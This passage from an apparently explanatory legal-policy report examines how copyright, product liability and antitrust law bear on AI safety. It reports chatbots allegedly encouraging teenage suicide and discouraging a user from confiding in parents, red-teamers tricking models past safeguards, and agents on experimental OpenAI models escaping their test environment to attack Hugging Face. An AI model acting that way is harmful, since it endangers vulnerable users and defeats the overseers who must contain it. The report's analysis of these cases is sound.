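The appeals court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", because Ross had used Westlaw's editorial work to build a rival to Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judges calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360 reported separately that the judges made a point of saying it did not concern generative AI. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat a general chatbot, which does many things that a newspaper or novel does not. It matters more to a developer that trains a specialised model on one company's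 product to replace that product.

The biggest American case was still undecided in mid-November 2026. It combines the Times's suit with about a dozen others against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides asked Stein in September to rule without a trial. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) counted 56 outside briefs that Stein allowed on 6 November. Actors' and writers' unions backed the claimants, while library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI.

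Judge Stein may rule differently on training and on retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page and uses it in an answer. The news publishers object to both, as PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) explains. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages probably was not. Such a ruling would require OpenAI to change its product but leave it free to train.

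European law has no general fair use defence, but it allows companies to copy works for automated analysis, called text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided by a Munich court in November 2025, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the models themselves contained the lyrics, that storing them there was copying, and that the mining exception did not cover it. It granted GEMA an injunction and damages, although OpenAI could still appeal. If a model's weights are an unlawful copy, copyright law can reach the model as well as the training files. But OpenAI might comply by removing or blocking the nine songs' lyrics, which would not affect anything else the model can do.

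### Could copyright slow frontier training?

Some features of copyright law would make it a powerful way to slow AI development. Nearly every developer of a frontier model copies protected works on a huge scale, and a copyright owner does not have to prove that the model harmed anyone. Damages rise with the number of works, so developers face the largest potential damages for the largest training runs. Publishers and record companies can pay for long lawsuits, and do not depend on a regulator's budget or willingness to act. An injunction could stop a training run before anyone knew what the finished model could do, which would be valuable if its dangers were hard to predict. A bad defeat for OpenAI might also push Congress towards the licensing law that Bullock and colleagues had in mind.

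Rijo reports that the Times and the other news publishers assert copyright in 10.8 million works. If each work counted separately, the minimum statutory damages would total $8.1 billion.

The record so far gives little support to this hope. The court in *Bartz* noted that Anthropic had released seven more versions of Claude since the first in March 2023. After the ruling, a developer in Anthropic's position had good reason to buy books, which cost far less than $3,000 each. Alsup also thought that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books at all, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and energy. If he was right, copyright makes training more expensive but does not prevent it.

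Higher costs favour rich companies. Anthropic announced $13 billion of new investment in September 2025, the same week it disclosed the size of its settlement. Ross closed in 2021, years before any court had ruled on fair use, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Its product was a search tool for lawyers, which few people would consider especially dangerous among AI systems.

Licences may be harder to buy than this suggests. Sag argues that the licensing deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the text a frontier model needs, and that no market will ever supply the rest. He offers this as a reason not to require licences, but someone who wanted to slow AI down could use it as a reason to require them. If Judge Stein held that training needed permission for every web page, OpenAI could not buy all the licences it would need to carry on as before. Copyright law could still slow AI development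 in this way, because the higher courts have not yet ruled on general chatbots.

The US government has tried to prevent that outcome. In September 2026 the Justice Department told Stein that training is fair use and warned that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also called the industry's success an important national security interest (Waldvogel 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*). If OpenAI loses, the government therefore seems more likely to respond with a law permitting training than with a licensing system.

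By contrast, Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act says that companies offering general-purpose models in Europe should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train, so that none gains an advantage by training under laxer rules (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*).

Copyright law could delay AI models, but it would delay dangerous and harmless ones alike. A model learns the same biology from licensed virology journals as from pirated ones, and a judge would have no reason to let safer models through first. Delay has some value to people who think every frontier model needs more scrutiny than it gets, but much less to those who want officials to distinguish between models.

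### What the lawsuits brought to light

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's internal documents, so copyright cases have revealed information that no safety rule required AI companies to publish at the time. *Bartz* revealed where Anthropic got its books, who downloaded them and how engineers chose among them. It also made public an internal message saying that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". In *Kadrey*, filings that became public in January 2025 quoted a Meta memo saying that its AI team could use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", apparently the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

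The *Bartz* order describes how Anthropic could remove a book or a whole category of text before training. A safety regulator might want a company to do that with detailed material on pathogens. Evidence of memorisation also matters for safety, because users might be able to extract a dangerous document that a model has memorised.

But lawyers can demand only what is relevant to their claims, and a copyright claim does not concern whether a company tested its model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies also resist disclosure. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing what went into its training data, then took it back. The dispute over the spreadsheet was still pending when Judge Alsup ruled, and he held the gaps in the evidence against the company.

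### Secrecy about training data

The lawsuits also penalize companies for disclosing their training data. In February 2023, Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed the training data, including Books3. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited that paper when they sued in July. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

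Secrecy about training data makes safety research harder. Outside researchers cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers, or whether it learned from hazardous material. Copyright is only one cause of this secrecy, and its share is hard to measure. OpenAI gave almost no details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, months before the New York Times sued, and cited competition and safety as its reasons. Even so, the risk of copyright suits gives lawyers good reason to advise developers today against disclosing their training data.

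### Legal risk for people who test models

US copyright law also bans breaking digital locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a protected work, even if they then copy nothing unlawfully. Congress wanted to deter piracy of films, music and software, but software makers can also use the section against people who study their products. In 2011 Sony sued George Hotz and others who had got past the locks on its PlayStation 3 console, and its eight claims included a breach of the Act.

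AI models run on software, and researchers often test them by trying to defeat their safeguards. A tester may write prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, or open a new account after the company closes the first. Because a court might have treated some of this as circumvention, researchers and security companies asked the US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions every three years, to exempt research into bias and other flaws in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

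The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' main problems came from companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts. It also doubted that many of the techniques counted as circumvention. If the office was right, section 1201 is a smaller obstacle than researchers feared. But its view does not bind courts, and an opinion that the ban probably does not apply is little reassurance to a researcher without a lawyer. An exemption would not have solved the larger problem, because companies could still suspend the accounts of people whose tests they disliked. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to do this.

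The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a company may describe an unwelcome test of its product as hacking. To prove that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, the newspaper prompted the chatbot until it did. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

### The order to keep deleted chats

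In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete. The news publishers suing OpenAI feared that people who had used the chatbot to read articles without subscribing would erase the evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them, along with "temporary" chats that users expected to disappear, but exempted Enterprise customers.

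OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users and might conflict with their right to erasure under the GDPR. Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already stored. In November Wang ordered the company to give the claimants 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

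The claimants needed the logs because they had no other way to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced articles in ordinary use. A sample was enough for this, but the first order had covered the deleted chats of people across the world who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case to oppose the order, and Wang refused.

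## Can product liability make AI developers take more care?

Privacy and copyright law can make an AI company pay even if its product never injures anyone, but a product liability claimant has to connect an injury to the way the company built or sold its product. That makes product liability a more natural tool for improving safety, and American families have used it against chatbot makers since October 2024. State attorneys general have since sued too, mostly under related laws against deceiving consumers.

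### What a claimant has to prove

A product liability claim requires a product, a defect, and an injury that the defect caused. The injury must be of a kind the law compensates, usually death, bodily harm or damage to property.

US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked axle, it has a manufacturing defect. If the axle is too weak on every car of that model, the model has a design defect. The third kind is a failure to warn of a hazard. Users of a chatbot generally get the same software, so product liability lawsuits over chatbots are mostly about design and warnings.

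Courts have two tests for a design defect. A design fails the consumer expectations test if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, and many states also require the claimant to describe a feasible safer design. California lets claimants use either test. If they use the risk-utility test and show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

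The first test suits a family whose child was using a chatbot for homework when it encouraged the child to die. It is less useful for hazards that ordinary people have no expectations about, such as a model's capabilities in virology. Under the second test, the family's lawyers can propose age checks, alerts to parents, or software that ends a conversation about self-harm. Lawyers will find it harder to describe a safer design if nobody knows how to remove the dangerous behaviour.

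To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this formula, skipping a $1 million test that would remove a 1% chance of $500 million in damage is negligent, because the test would prevent an expected loss of $5 million. Product liability is often called strict, meaning that a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state.

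Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. A suicide or a shooting involves a person's own decision, and courts have traditionally held that such a decision breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. OpenAI relies on this rule in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On misuse in general, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies' own public warnings make it harder for them to call misuse unforeseeable, but that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

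### Is software a product?

Judges developed product liability for physical goods such as soft drinks and cars, and have hesitated to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California ruled for the publisher because product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product.

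In 2020, however, another appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a program that scored defendants in New Jersey to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A mother had sued after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The court held that the program was not a product, because it was neither a tangible good sold commercially nor anything similar.

A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia because it gives out ideas in words, and the chart because people use it as a tool. A company that sells remote access can also argue that it provides a service, which product liability does not normally cover. The reply is that the company designs one system, sells it to millions of people, and can find its faults far more easily than any of them can. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the few decisions on the question, and the most common answer appeared to be that software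 was a product only if it was part of a physical one.

A claimant who fails to show that an AI system is a product can still sue for negligence, which applies to almost any risky activity. Product status matters because it may remove the need to prove carelessness and can extend liability to component suppliers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on a heroine from *Game of Thrones*. Many of the conversations were romantic or sexual. In February 2024 he killed himself, moments after exchanging messages with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

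The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true and asks only whether the law would allow the claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. She held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas or expression within it.

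That distinction follows the mushroom case, but it is hard to maintain here. Garcia claims that the characters' words harmed her son, and a missing age check matters only because of what they then said to him. Conway connected the words to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning might fail for an adult user, because an age check would have let them in.

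Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. American courts had used it to reject claims that songs, films or games drove young people to suicide or violence. Conway was not ready to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output was speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, as the Free Speech Center notes, so the defence could have returned later in the case.

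*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech organisation FIRE, criticised the judge's analysis of whether chatbot output is speech as cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argued that the ruling was wrong. Their strongest point is that readers have an interest in receiving words whether or not a person wrote each sentence. But a negligent design claim about age checks or how the app responds to a suicidal user need not depend on whether the output is speech.

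In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and because of the settlement, no appeals court will review it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope. He also thought lawsuits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

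In November 2025, before it settled, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the core of the service. Regulators and legislators were also pressing it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, but few safety measures in the industry have lost a company so much of its young audience.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the San Francisco cases

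Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that the chatbot gave their son information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

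This allegation makes *Raine* a better test of design than *Garcia*. If software could recognise the danger, a safer alternative is easy to describe, because OpenAI could have used the detector to stop the conversation. The parents claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence, among other things.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited terms of use that required parental permission for under-18s and told users not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. A jury might accept some of this as evidence on causation. The terms are a weaker defence, because product liability covers foreseeable misuse and a company that offers homework help can foresee that teenagers will ignore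 its terms. OpenAI had acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later.

Other families also sued. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the claimants blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT for a 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge could handle their common questions. According to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026), the claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

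In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. *Raine* has not yet reached a verdict on whether ChatGPT was defective.

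In a separate case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's lawsuit merely because a related suit was under way in state court. The ruling was procedural, but the death of his mother, who was not the user, raises the question of whether non-users can sue over harm from an AI system. This matters for larger AI accidents, whose victims may never have used the system. US product liability law generally lets such bystanders sue.

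### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected American internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Someone defamed on a discussion site can sue the person who wrote the post but usually not the site.

The protection ends if the company helped to create the content. ChatGPT composes its answers, so OpenAI looks more like an author than a host. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Companies can argue that it covers some outputs, because the user supplies the prompt and other people wrote the training text. This argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes someone else's web page than when it composes a suicide note.

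Claimants can also get around section 230 by attacking the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let them proceed because they objected to the filter and not to anyone's post. Character Technologies did not use section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, but OpenAI listed it among its defences in *Raine*.

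Van der Merwe and colleagues think a similar, unconditional immunity for frontier AI companies would be a mistake. They think an immunity limited to companies that follow certain safety rules is more defensible, although it would give those companies less reason to do more than the rules require.

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land reports that the suit makes ten claims, including strict liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy organisation, welcomed the suit, arguing that no law exempts AI.

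On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The eight share outside lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, as Bernard and Hendrix noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general all allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to how the company handles children's data and to a design that imitates human emotion to keep people talking.

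The suits differ in their details and in the laws they use:

- Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.
- Iowa uses its Consumer Fraud Act. It objects to missing warnings and restrictions, and has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.
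- Kansas and West Virginia rely on their general consumer protection laws. West Virginia's attorney general also says that ChatGPT has no age verification.
- Montana adds claims under state privacy law.
- Nebraska combines two older consumer laws with a newer act on the design of online services for children, as Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, reports.
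- Arkansas and Idaho accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety.

All eight cases are at an early stage. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has built-in protections for children, including break reminders and limits on what teenagers see, and that teenagers use it for an average of less than 15 minutes a day. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

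A state that sues over deception can often win by showing that a company misled its residents, while a family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said her state's law lets her act for all the Iowans who were hurt. Her Kansas counterpart, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). But a law on deception also gives companies a reason to promise less. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, so companies cannot avoid such claims just by keeping quiet, but they may prefer a longer warning to a safer model.

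Some of the states want much more than better warnings. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports demands to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A court that found only misleading advertising would struggle to justify such an order. The demand stretches the remedy, since consumer protection laws are an odd basis for a judge to decide which AI research may proceed.

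California took a more direct approach in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing.

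In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes from a company's test and damages machines worldwide. They thought the company might be liable for negligence. California instead relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which prohibits unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares. Cities and states used public nuisance against polluted rivers and blocked roads, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger as well as pay. Nuisance is better suited to prevention than product liability is, because no individual has to be injured first.

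The reach of nuisance law is uncertain. A California appeals court in 2017 upheld an order against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioid drugs. OpenAI's tests arguably fit nuisance law better than lead paint or opioids do, because the company controlled the source of the danger when it spread. Days before California sued, four civil society groups brought a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies over loss-of-control incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders and relies only on unfair competition law.

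### The European Union's new rules

EU legislators have settled much of the argument over software. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985, defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use over a network. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, to products that companies put on the market after that date.

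The new directive still distinguishes products from information. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that this advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could try to compare a chatbot's answer to the newspaper's advice, but the new directive clearly covers AI systems, which makes the comparison harder than it was for the encyclopedia.

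A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its own later update. The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

First, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. US litigants already have broad powers of this kind, but such powers are unusual in many European countries.

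Second, courts must presume some facts unless the company disproves them. They must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, courts must presume a defect, or the causal link, once the claimant shows that it is likely.

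In a case like *Raine*, these rules could require OpenAI to hand over its monitoring records or face a presumption that ChatGPT was defective. They would help less in a case like Hugging Face's, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of frontier models may often rely on this defence, since they admit they do not fully understand how their models work. Member states can remove the defence.

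The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those for harms outside product liability, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's legislators. Several governments and industry groups thought the directive unnecessary alongside the new product rules and the AI Act, and the Commission wanted to reduce burdens on business. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to the national rules of the 27 member states.

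### A harm larger than the company

However courts rule on chatbots, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk entirely would be worth up to that much each year.

The company's expected loss is smaller because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend up to about $50 million on the precaution, or 5% of what the precaution is worth to everyone. In general, the incentive equals the chance of the accident multiplied by the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller.

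| Damage | Expected loss to society per year | Expected loss to the company per year | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |

A start-up worth $1 billion with the same model would have a reason to spend only $100,000 a year. The calculation leaves out motives other than liability. Executives presumably want to avoid causing a disaster, and a company might take precautions to protect its reputation or to avoid new regulation. But the calculation assumes that courts would be working normally after the disaster and would award full damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair.

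Compulsory insurance could raise the company's share of the cost, since it would have to pay premiums before any accident. The United States created a special liability and insurance system for nuclear power in 1957. But an insurer covering AI would have to price a risk with no precedent and would normally limit its payout, and no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

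Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed changes to tort law in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts cannot make a company pay after a catastrophe, but they can make it pay for the risk when the same kind of carelessness causes a smaller accident. Weil would have them add punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, to reflect the uninsurable risk the company took. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement he would drop in these cases. He would also treat the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that claimants need not prove negligence.

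In the example above, ordinary liability leaves $950 million of the expected yearly loss uncovered. Suppose the company's carelessness also creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage, such as an AI agent breaking into a bank. To make up the difference, a court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, because a tenth of that is $950 million. The company could pay this and survive, so expecting to pay it would give the company a reason to spend on precautions before either accident happened.

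The award would be 475 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $180 million, which would add only $18 million of the missing $950 million to the company's expected yearly cost. The Court also held in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm. A statute that set out the purpose and the formula might make Weil's scheme easier to defend in court, but it could not override the constitutional limits, and it would be a new law written for the purpose rather than a use of existing law.

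A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be a tenth as large, and expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by more than that. Weil can answer that ordinary liability also relies on an estimate, since it in effect sets the uncovered risk at zero. Safety regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can revise a rule as they learn more, while a $9.5 billion judgment against one company is hard to reverse.

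Companies might react by hiding risks instead of reducing them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can already discourage a developer from investigating hazards, because records of what it finds may help a future claimant. Larger awards would strengthen that motive, although strict liability would weaken it, since claimants would no longer need those records to prove carelessness. Companies would also settle more cases, as Character Technologies did. The scheme could still work, because a family with a strong claim to punitive damages could demand a larger settlement, but the public would learn less about what went wrong.

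Weil's method works only if smaller accidents come first, are common enough, and have the same causes as the catastrophe. In the example, if the chance of the smaller accident were below about 1 in 500 a year, the necessary award would exceed the company's entire worth. California attributes about 80 losses of control to OpenAI, which suggests that this kind of risk does produce early accidents. But a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce none, and a model whose first serious misuse was the release of a pathogen might not produce any either.

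## Does antitrust law reduce AI risks, or block companies from reducing them?

Liability gives each AI company a reason to be careful, but a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to hold back together, but antitrust law restricts such agreements. The law might also make AI safer, however, by limiting how much power over the technology a few companies can gather.

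### Inquiries into cloud partnerships

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most start-ups can afford. The leading start-ups therefore made deals with cloud companies, which rent out the computers in their data centres. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Competition officials in the United States and Britain asked whether such deals let the cloud companies control possible rivals without buying them.

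In January 2024 the FTC, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered the five companies to supply information about their deals. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue, some rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that this could leave other developers short of computing power and skilled people, make it costly to switch cloud suppliers, and give the investors sensitive technical information. But the FTC was using a power to study markets, and its report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any changes.

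Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used merger law to look at five AI partnerships and imposed no conditions on any of them. Under that law, it can investigate a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the businesses are large enough.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, outside merger law | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
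| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, cleared | Hiring most of the staff counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, outside merger law | The businesses were too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, outside merger law | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 and had not since gained control |

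Customers have had little more success. The complaint in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) alleges that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is anticompetitive and injured the claimants. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users, who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud.

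### Would less concentrated power make AI safer?

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly, a market with only a few powerful companies, would harm national security, society and politics as well as the economy. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all. A handful of very rich companies may also block the laws meant to restrain them. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust lawsuits. The partnership inquiries fit that view, since officials spent more than a year on deals they left unchanged.

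The market for models may be less concentrated than the markets that supply it. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, worries mainly that companies that already dominate chips, cloud computing and operating systems could use that power to take over AI services. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem for now, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing that the country had at least five frontier developers overtaking each other every week.

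People who worry about AI accidents see that weekly overtaking as the problem. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. For the five to be as safe as one company with a 1% chance, each would have to cut its chance to about 0.2%. Competition might make them more careful if customers could see which models were safer, but it might equally push them to skip tests.

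The calculation covers only accidents. If the danger is that a company's owners use AI to gain power over everyone else, five companies are probably safer than one, because they can keep each other in check. So whether breaking up an AI company would improve safety depends on which danger is greater, and neither an FTC economist nor a judge in an antitrust case has to decide that.

Antitrust law has a clearer safety benefit when companies collude to avoid safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls so that none would have to spend money to keep up with a cleaner rival. They settled that year under a court order that banned such agreements. AI companies could make a similar pact, such as agreeing not to compete on safeguards that annoy customers.

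### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main obstacle to safety agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A claimant has to show an agreement, because section 1 does not apply to a company that decides alone to stop selling something. A claimant who wins damages receives three times the loss.

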